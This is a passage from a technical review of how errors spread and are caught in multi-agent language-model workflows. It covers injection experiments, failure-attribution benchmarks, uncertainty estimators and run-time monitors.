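| Star: a central agent, the hub, directs the others | LangGraph, CrewAI | In a jump, once the hub adopted it |
| Mesh: agents broadcast messages to one another | AutoGen, CAMEL | To nearly every agent within three message steps |

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. Some of these workflows had an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

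Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation similar to those for infectious diseases. Let $s_i(t)$ be the chance that agent $i$ holds the false claim after $t$ steps. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\big)\Big],$$

where the product covers the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The number $\beta$ is the chance that one message from an agent holding the claim persuades a reader, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim at a given step. The part in square brackets has the same form as the PropUQ-MAS rule, but it follows a single claim over time.

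In the mesh, the fitted $\beta$ was 0.37, so an agent usually did not adopt the claim after reading a single message. But an agent that reads four others holding the claim has an 84% chance of adopting it in one step (1 − 0.63⁴). In the chain, $\beta$ was 0.92. The fitted $\delta$ was at most 0.025 in every pattern, so agents rarely dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

The equation also predicts that a rare error will start to multiply if $\beta\,\rho(A)$ exceeds $\delta$. Here $A$ is a table of which agents read which others, and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If five agents all read one another, $\rho(A)$ is 4, so $\beta\,\rho(A)$ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the $\delta$ of 0.025. In a strict chain, where no message goes back, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the equation predicts no growth. An error can still pass from the first agent to the last,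 so a developer can't use this condition to rule out spread along a chain.

The design probably made the claim spread more easily than an ordinary mistake would. The first agent received it as a developer instruction, which models are trained to follow. A notice about where data are stored is also hard to check from general knowledge.

Xie and colleagues also argue that false claims become harder to correct over time. As evidence, they report 1.0 contaminated rounds of work when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But this measure includes erroneous material produced before the intervention, so it would increase with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

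### Where the error enters

In the two star frameworks, the claim spread much further from the hub than from a worker. All the agents adopted it when Xie and colleagues planted it in the hub, but when they planted it in a worker, the final share of agents holding it was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. These figures include the worker that received the claim, which would make up 10% of a workflow of ten agents. The hub therefore stopped most of the spread from workers.

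In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how a planted factual error affected final answers to HotpotQA questions. They tested six kinds of workflow built with Qwen models of 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. When every agent that read the task material saw the error, accuracy averaged over the workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent saw the error.

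Agents that all read the same wrong passage are likely to agree on the same mistake, but an agent that still has the correct passage can contradict one that read the wrong version.

The loss of accuracy also depended on how the agents communicated. When all agents saw the error, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a limited number of feedback rounds. The largest model was the most accurate without injected errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points in the multi-agent workflows when all agents saw the error.

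### Earlier mistakes can cause new ones

An agent can pass on a wrong figure while doing its own work correctly, as the analyst does. Reading earlier mistakes might also make the agent worse at its own work. PropUQ-MAS assumes this doesn't happen, because it treats an agent's own errors as unrelated to the errors it accepts.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a single model that kept a running total. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The score therefore measured only new errors.

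The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of conversation length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong.

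Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest it comes from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing earlier turns from the conversation reduced the effect in models that answered directly. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

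This is good evidence that errors can lead to more errors in a model that answers directly, but it may not apply to the many current models that reason first. Adding numbers is also an artificial task, although Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including ALFWorld and GAIA. The running-total experiment used only a model's own record. An agent might be less likely to imitate mistakes in another agent's messages, or it might treat them as examples of the output it should produce.

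### What an amplification factor of 17 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report much larger error growth. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. Teams of independent agents, whose outputs the software joined without checking, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Teams with a central agent that checked the others' work amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

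Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the tokens in the run records, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factors do not mean that teams failed 17 or 4 times as often as a single agent. A separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Because a team can fail at most 100% of the time, this ratio could reach 17.2 only if the single agent failed less than 6% of the time, and the single agents failed far more often than that.

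The product rule also limits how much independent agents can raise the failure rate. If each of $n$ agents is wrong with probability $p$, the task fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. With three agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the failure rate is 14.3%, or 2.9 times that of one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this bound and presents it alongside the factors of 17.2 and 4.4, which measure something different.

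How a team affected the failure rate also depended heavily on the task. On a financial analysis benchmark, the single agent failed 65% of the time on average, compared with 37% for a team with a central agent. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the single agent failed 43% of the time, compared with 83% for a team of independent agents.

Kim and colleagues planted no errors, so the losses in planning are not clear evidence that errors spread. A team can also fail because it wastes its computing budget, without any agent adopting another's mistake. In one case, a centralized team assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the available materials and a third to make the object, although only the last step was necessary. Each team had the same computing budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer turns.

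### When later agents remove errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that errors usually shrank along the chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers did not plant any errors. They split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim for hallucination, or unsupported content, using reference facts and a language-model judge. Higher scores meant more hallucination.

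In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. In the chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also matched claims between one answer and the next to find out what happened to them:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It became less doubtful | 19.4% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
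| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| A true claim became wrong or was lost needlessly | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The fall in the score partly reflects the choice of models. The main runs seem to have always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The average score for Llama equals the average for the third position, and the other averages fit this order. If Llama hallucinates less than GPT-5.3 on these subjects, the score would fall even if the earlier answers had no effect on Llama.

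A further test varied the order in which the models answered, so GPT-5.3 could be compared with itself. Its average score was 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it answered last. This difference is a little over half of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 in the main three-agent runs. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help, but the full fall overstates the benefit.

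The choice of measure matters even more. Hallucination fell by 36%, but factual accuracy, which is how well the claims agreed with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. This means inaccuracy rose by about a tenth. Response quality also fell slightly at each hand-off. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this to agents that remove valid details along with doubtful ones, or replace specific statements with vaguer ones. A single agent had a factual accuracy of 0.792, and one that could retrieve documents reached 0.815. The chain was less accurate than both, although it had the lowest hallucination score.

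The hallucination score includes a penalty for claims that resemble known patterns of hallucination, and the formula makes this penalty greater than zero for every claim, so a score of 0.272 does not mean that 27% of the claims were false.

### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

If agents differ in how they respond to errors, measuring each one might predict what a whole workflow will do. Yu and colleagues propose a method for this called REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It works in four stages:

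1. Run the workflow with and without a planted error, and have a language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs.
2. Estimate how differences in the task material and in earlier messages combine to change each agent's input.
3. Estimate how much of that change appears in the agent's output.
4. For a new task, measure the difference at the point where the error enters, and apply the estimates to one agent after another until the final output.

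Each score has four parts, which cover factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. If $f_v$ lists the differences in everything agent $v$ reads, the model is

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}},$$

where $x_v^{\text{in}}$ and $x_v^{\text{out}}$ are the differences in the agent's input and output. The tables of numbers $A_v$ and $M_v$ come from regression on the paired runs and contain no negative values.

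When a single score measures the change, the predicted change at the end of a chain is the initial change multiplied by the fraction each agent passes on. Suppose a planted figure changes the search agent's input by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the search agent passes on 90% of the change, the analyst all of it and the writer half, the predicted change in the final report is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the writer also read the search agent's message directly, that path would add to the predicted change.

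Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions they had not used to fit it. They ranked conditions, such as different errors and starting points, by how strongly the final output responded. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.84 across the three models (range 0.83 to 0.85), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output.

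Part of this advantage may come from an uneven comparison. The direct regression used the same coefficients whether an error was shown to all agents or only one, while REPA used information about where each error entered. Since errors shown to all agents did far more damage, this information alone could improve the ranking considerably. A fairer test would give it to the direct regression too.

REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, the average rank correlation was 0.81, but a good ranking didn't guarantee accurate sizes: for photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 and the average error was 0.39. The model that scored the differences in the main test received details of the planted errors, with an instruction to ignore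 them, so its scoring was not fully blind.

The equations assume that doubling the change in an agent's input doubles the change in its output. This assumption would fail if, for example, an analyst accepted €480 million instead of €400 million but rejected €400 billion as absurd. Because none of the coefficients can be negative, an extra wrong message can never reduce the predicted damage, even if it contradicts another message and prompts an agent to check. The result measures how far the output moves from that of a clean run, not the probability of failure, and the clean run may itself be wrong.

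### Choosing where to repair a workflow

Yu and colleagues also used the method to find faulty agents. They disabled agents by replacing their instructions with an order to return only a placeholder. A disabled agent leaves later agents with less to work on, so the largest decline may appear in an agent other than the faulty one. REPA subtracts the decline that would be explained by the agents supplying an agent's input, then selects the agent with the largest remaining decline. In a test, it picked the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a rule that chose the agent with the largest change.

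Each method could then restore the original instructions of one agent. Accuracy was about 17% with the faults in place, 31% after REPA's repair and 32% in the intact workflow. REPA's repair therefore recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but a placeholder is an obvious fault. The test did not include an agent that returns a fluent but wrong figure, which would be harder to find.

In a separate experiment, only the agent that REPA selected received retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval, and the workflows used 16% more tokens. Giving the same documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one. It was clearly more accurate with the 14-billion-parameter model, 2 points more accurate with the 9-billion-parameter model, and 4 points less accurate with the largest model.

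The experiment did not inject errors, so it shows that well-placed evidence improves ordinary answers but did not test whether it stops a known error from spreading. REPA's choice of agent worked better than giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow. But the experiment did not compare it with choosing a single agent at random, which would show how much of the 19-point gain depends on the choice.

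### Why some studies find growth and others find shrinkage

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in design:

| Study | Source of the error | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Planted in the first agent's instructions | Share of agents that adopted it | Rose to 100% in five of six frameworks |
| Sinha and colleagues | Planted in a model's own record | Accuracy of each new step | Fell in models that answered directly |
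| Yu and colleagues | Planted in one agent's input | Accuracy of the final answer | Fell by about 2 to 4 points |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Arose naturally | Hallucination score | Fell by 36% over three agents |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Arose naturally | Factual accuracy | Fell by 2 points over three agents |

Experimenters usually plant errors they expect agents to believe, while natural errors range from obvious slips to convincing falsehoods. Suppose a first answer contains ten false claims, and later agents remove nine but all adopt the tenth. Averaged over the ten claims, errors fall by 90%, but a study that planted only the tenth would find that it spread to every agent.

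The agents also had different jobs in the two studies. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, agents answered the same question again after seeing the earlier answers, and they could draw on their own knowledge of subjects such as DNA. In many of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, each agent uses the previous agent's output to start a different task. A programmer agent that receives a design naming the wrong data source has no particular reason to reopen that decision. The analyst in the revenue example likewise has no particular reason to check the figure, because its job is only to divide it.

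The studies also use different baselines. Jamshidi and colleagues compare the last agent with the first, while an injection experiment compares a run that contains an error with a clean one, so the same workflow can show a falling failure rate in one comparison and a rising one in the other. Suppose the first agent's answer is right 60% of the time, and the workflow's final answer is right 75% of the time in clean runs but 65% of the time after someone plants an error. The failure rate falls from 40% to 25% in the first comparison and rises from 25% to 35% in the second.

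One way to separate these explanations is to plant errors in chains that also make natural ones and score both kinds the same way. Jamshidi and colleagues list such runs in their experimental design, along with chains of five and seven agents, but report results only for natural errors in chains of two and three agents.

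## What recorded failures show about where errors begin

Experimenters know where an injected error begins, but when a workflow fails by itself, someone has to find the origin in the record of the run. Researchers have labelled such records in two main ways. The MAST dataset identifies the kinds of failure that occurred in a run, and Who&When identifies the agent and step that caused the failure. Neither dataset measures how often upstream errors are repaired.

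### Kinds of failure in MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general assistance. Six experts first read about 150 runs without a fixed list of faults and grouped what they found. The result was MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of labels | Most common kinds |
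|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

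Three experts tested the definitions on 15 runs, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 on two frameworks that had not been used to write the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. Its kappa against the experts' labels was 0.77, and it missed 23% of the failures they had marked.

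The shares add up to 100% of the labels, not of the runs, so a run counts once for each kind of failure marked in it. One record in *MAD*, the public version of the dataset, has at least nine of the 14 kinds marked.

The categories also describe symptoms more than causes. In the MetaGPT framework, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the design was the same. But design matters too. In the ChatDev framework, giving agents clearer roles reportedly raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%, with no change of model. MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many checking failures, so a different mix of frameworks would have changed the share of failures in each category. The models are also old by now.

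The two kinds of faulty checking, which together make up 17.3% of labels, most closely match an inherited error that goes undetected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which the later stages of a sequential workflow gave a confident probability without checking that the upstream evidence had any substance.

Withholding information accounts for only 0.85% of labels. In Cemri and colleagues' example, a supervisor agent tries to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent that runs the app has seen that the username must be a phone number but reports only that the login failed. An annotator can spot this omission because the phone-number requirement appears elsewhere in the record. Doubt that an agent never wrote down doesn't appear anywhere in the record, so the low share is weak evidence that hand-offs rarely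 lose doubt.

### The decisive step

MAST's labels apply to a whole run. To find where a failure began, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Let $\tau$ be a run, $\tau^{(t)}$ the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ equal to 1 for failure and 0 for success. Then

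$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

In the revenue example, any of three corrections leads to the right answer: replacing €480 million with €400 million at the first step, replacing the analyst's €240,000 with €200,000, or correcting the writer's paragraph. The word "earliest" singles out the search agent because its step comes first.

The step where an error begins need not be the most uncertain one. Suppose the search agent is 95% confident in its figure and the analyst is 99% confident in its calculation, but the writer is only 80% confident because it can't decide how to round the result. A monitor looking for the least confident step would pick the writer. The failure also becomes visible only in the writer's paragraph, when a reader who knows the division's revenue sees that €240,000 is too high.

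Real records show the same delay. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a run from Who&When in which a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page. The agent spends later steps trying to recover and goes wrong again. These later steps can look worse than the click, an effect the researchers call downstream contamination.

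The definition is ambiguous about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which could mean making every later action correct or letting the agents carry on as they normally would. Suppose the search agent opens last year's report, notices the mistake, opens the right report and then copies the wrong line. Under the first reading, fixing the harmless first slip makes the run succeed, because the copying error is fixed too, so the first slip counts as decisive. Under the second, fixing the first slip changes nothing, and the copying error is decisive. The second reading is closer to what people mean by a cause, but agents vary from run to run, so a correction changes the chance of success and may not determine the outcome.

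Some failures have no decisive step on the second reading. If the revenue and the number of employees are both wrong, correcting only one usually still leaves a wrong answer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) therefore labels every step that is faulty given what came before it, is never corrected and contributes to the failure. The analyst's division would not be labelled, because it was correct given its inputs.

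Other papers use the same term differently. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest one from which the system cannot recover. An analyst that can reopen the annual report could still recover from the search agent's mistake, so under this definition the origin of a failure and its decisive error can be different steps.

### How experts labelled Who&When

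Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for the question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of up to five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the runs among themselves and spent 84 hours on them in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion, and then each reviewed another's work. Zhang and colleagues don't describe rerunning any workflow with the supposed mistake corrected, and Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators usually can't. The labels are therefore careful judgements about what would have happened in such a rerun.

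The written instructions also differ from the formula. Under the instructions, the expert first chooses the agent that made the most serious mistake, then one of that agent's steps. Suppose the search agent returns a slightly outdated figure, which is enough to make the answer wrong, and the analyst later multiplies instead of dividing. An expert following the instructions could choose the analyst, even if the formula, on its first reading, selects the search agent.

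### How often automated methods find the labelled step

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the agent that made the mistake and the step where it occurred. They tested three methods: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the mistake. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, when it did not know the right answer to the original question.

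| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole record | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. The often-quoted best results, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, are averages that include tests where GPT-4o was given the right answer. Naming the agent is easier than finding the step because one agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

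These scores are no longer current. *ReCast* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method with GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models named the right step in 11% to 32% of cases across Who&When and a successor benchmark, TraceElephant. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, which gives judges fuller records of each run. Newer models help, but methods designed for the task have helped more. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared several of these methods in October 2026, again without access to the right answers. The figures are the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step.

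| Method and model | Who&When, generated | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, generated | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 20.6 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-4o | 38.6 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

ErrorProbe has one model propose a diagnosis and another verify it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP, had the highest scores on Who&When in this comparison, but it still missed the labelled step in more than half of the runs. Each test used half of the runs, so the Magentic-One part of Who&When had only 29, and a single run changes the score by 3.4 percentage points. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also used labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings. *DeFA* (2026) and *FALAT* (2026) test their methods on all 184 runs, so their scores aren't directly comparable with these.

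SOAP works backwards through a run. It gives each step a score $S_i$ for how unusual the step looks in the internal representations of a language model. It then adds evidence from later steps:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links each of them to step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the search agent, the analyst and the writer score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8. Without the second term, SOAP would blame the writer. With $\gamma = 1$ and links only between neighbours, the totals are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, so it would blame the analyst, because the formula moves suspicion back by only one link. If the writer drew equally on both earlier messages, the totals would be 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80, and SOAP would correctly pick the search agent.

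A much larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 runs, but its errors are injected, according to *CatchBench* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them. High scores on injected errors may not carry over to natural failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found superficial cues in Who&When Pro that can help a judge find the faulty step without comparing steps.

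Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that language models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one. This fits the experts' uncertainty, but it doesn't explain results below random guessing, because random guesses are scored against the same labels.

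### What failed runs leave out

These datasets show that particular failures occur in the systems sampled. Who&When can also show which agents the experts blamed most often. But it contains no successful runs, so it misses most upstream errors that a later agent repairs, because those runs usually succeed.

A dataset of failed runs can't show how often later agents repair errors. Suppose two workflows each complete 1,000 runs. In the first, the search agent returns a wrong figure 200 times and later agents repair 150 of these errors. In the second, it returns a wrong figure 50 times and later agents repair none. Both workflows have 50 failed runs in which the error began with the search agent, so their failure data would look the same, although the repair rates are 75% and zero. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also studies only incorrect runs and acknowledges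 that this leaves out problems in correct ones. Estimating repair rates requires the injection and claim-tracking experiments described earlier, or labelling errors in successful runs as well.

For the same reason, Who&When can't show how often a doubtful step leads to failure. Steps with 60% confidence may precede many failures but even more successes.

### Uncertainty scores and labelled origins

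One study does compare a confidence score with the labelled steps. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, tested Self-Certainty, which measures how sure a model is of each token, by checking whether the step with the lowest score was the decisive one. They compared it with their own measure, progress advantage:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

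Here $\pi^*$ is the probability that a fully trained model gives to an action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that an earlier version of the same model gives it. A low value means the final stage of training made the action less likely. Progress advantage found the decisive step more often than Self-Certainty did. On the Magentic-One runs, it came close to AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for this task.

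This is only indirect evidence about an agent's own uncertainty. Small open models calculated the scores from the finished records, whereas GPT-4o agents produced the generated runs. A small model may assign a low probability to a step even if the agent that took it was highly confident. A direct test would record each agent's token probabilities or stated confidence during the run and compare them with the labels.

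No one seems to have published such a test for SAUP, UProp, RUPA or PropUQ-MAS. Lin and colleagues already list a method that estimates which component caused a failure by combining disagreement between samples with agents' assessments of their own work. The benchmark results for the four estimators mostly measure how well they predict whether a run or an answer is wrong, and a score can do that well while pointing to the wrong step. *Last Step Matters* found that stated confidence became more informative about failure as a run neared its end, which may be long after the decisive step.

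## Using propagated uncertainty to monitor a running workflow

A monitor that scores each output as the workflow produces it could prompt a correction before an error reaches the final answer, whereas diagnosing a failure after the run is too late to correct that run. Whether monitoring helps depends on both what the correction can change and how well the score predicts failure. In tests of single agents, acting on a score has raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by more than 25 in others. There is much less evidence from workflows with several agents.

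### Decisions at a hand-off

When the search agent sends its revenue figure to the analyst, a monitor can let the run continue, check the figure against the annual report, ask the user which revenue they meant, rerun the search agent, or stop the run. Checking the figure works if there is an independent source, and asking the user works if the request was ambiguous. Rerunning the search agent helps only if its mistakes vary from run to run. Stopping makes sense if no other action is likely to produce the right answer, or if the next step would be irreversible.

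An alarm based only on the analyst's local uncertainty would miss the inherited error. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.30, the search agent's uncertainty is 0.40, the analyst's local uncertainty is 0.01, and the analyst accepts wrong figures 95% of the time. The PropUQ-MAS rule gives the analyst a propagated uncertainty of 0.39, which is above the threshold.

A local alarm at every agent would have caught this case earlier, at the search agent, but it would still miss small uncertainties that add up. If the revenue figure has an uncertainty of 0.20 and the number of employees has 0.15, neither sets off an alarm, but an analyst that accepts both has a propagated uncertainty of at least 0.32.

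Such an alarm should be handled at the step that produced the doubtful figure. Once someone has confirmed the revenue figure, the monitor should lower its uncertainty and recalculate the scores for later steps. Otherwise the same uncertainty would set off another alarm at the writer.

### Which methods work during a run

A developer can calculate a score from the agents' uncertainty or train a separate model as a monitor. *AgentForesight* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter auditor that, at each step, reads the multi-agent run so far and decides whether to raise an alarm. The table compares this auditor with the estimators from the benchmark tests.

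| Method | Score during the run? | Extra computation | Token probabilities | Labelled runs | Several sources for one step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Yes, from the steps so far | Small model to compare texts | Needed | Only with the hidden Markov model | No |
| UProp | No | Ten runs, with ten alternatives at each step | Partly needed | Not needed | No |
| RUPA | Yes | Separate model to compare texts | Needed | Not needed | Yes, inferred from wording |
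| PropUQ-MAS | Yes | Short self-ratings by each agent | Optional | Not needed | Yes |
| MATU | No | Ten runs | Not needed | Not needed | One score for the whole workflow |
| UMAS | After each round | Almost none | Needed | Not needed | Only agents answering the same question |
| *AgentForesight* | Yes | One auditor call per step | Not needed | Needed, with the decisive error marked | Yes |

UProp and MATU suit later review, such as finding which kinds of request give unstable results. They rely on repeated runs, which are slow and can repeat side effects. For example, running a workflow that sends an email ten times would send ten emails. Of the estimators, PropUQ-MAS is the best fit for live use because it scores each output in a single pass and handles several sources of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues suggest using its scores to decide when to replan, call an outside verifier or stop early.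 PropUQ-MAS can calculate a score without labels, but a developer still needs past runs with known outcomes to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

Trained monitors differ in the labels they need. According to *Dream2Discern* (2026), which also predicts failures in multi-agent runs, the TRACES method learns from the final outcome of each run, which is much easier to record than the decisive error. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine failure warnings with a map of the events that led to them, so that a person can see what to inspect. Their method beat the strongest alternative in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. This comparison tested only prediction, so it does not show whether an intervention would have saved the runs.

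### What a moderate score catches

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with equal variance. If the threshold flags 10% of successful runs, the share of failures that the monitor catches is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) - 1.28\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the average score of successful runs. The table shows what this means in numbers of runs.

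| AUROC | Failures caught (of 200) | Good runs flagged (of 800) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.634 | 43 | 80 | 35% |
| 0.678 | 53 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 74 | 80 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 80 | 64% |

The top two rows use the average AUROC of text probability in Liu and colleagues' tests, first without propagation and then with it. Under these assumptions, propagation would catch about ten more failures with the same number of false alarms.

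With an AUROC of 0.75, the monitor raises 154 alarms and catches 74 of the 200 failures. Checking 154 runs at random would catch about 31. But the monitor misses the other 126 failures, and 15% of the runs it doesn't flag will fail. If failures are rare, most alarms are false. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the same monitor would catch about 7 and flag 98 successful runs.

A high AUROC can also make a score seem more useful during a run than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified for a predictor that scores each task before the agent starts, using only the task's properties. Such a predictor can help a developer decide which tasks to give to a stronger system, but not which hand-off to interrupt, because its score never changes during the run.

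### Intervention advantage

To choose between actions, a monitor needs an estimate of how much each would improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage as

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t].$$

Here $h_t$ is the record of the run up to step $t$, $i$ is an intervention such as a check, and $U$ is the value of the outcome. do($i$) means that the monitor carries out the intervention. If $U$ leaves out the resources that intervening uses, the advantage has to outweigh them.

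Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 10 and a check costs 1. Two runs each have a 60% chance of failing. In one, the annual report lists the division's revenue clearly, so a check would raise the chance of success from 40% to 90%. In the other, the report doesn't give that figure, so a check would change nothing. The expected values are:

| | Continue | Check | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
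| The report lists the division's revenue | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| The report doesn't list it | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The monitor should check the figure in one run and stop the other run, but even a perfectly calibrated risk score would be the same for both.

A threshold on risk is the best policy in a simpler case, where the only alternative to continuing is to stop and take a fixed penalty. In the example, stopping is better than continuing once the chance of failure exceeds 50%. Lin and colleagues point out that a threshold works here because the benefit of stopping always rises with risk. In a workflow, however, the benefit of intervening can disappear as the risk grows. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but checking the revenue figure does little good once the writer has emailed the report.

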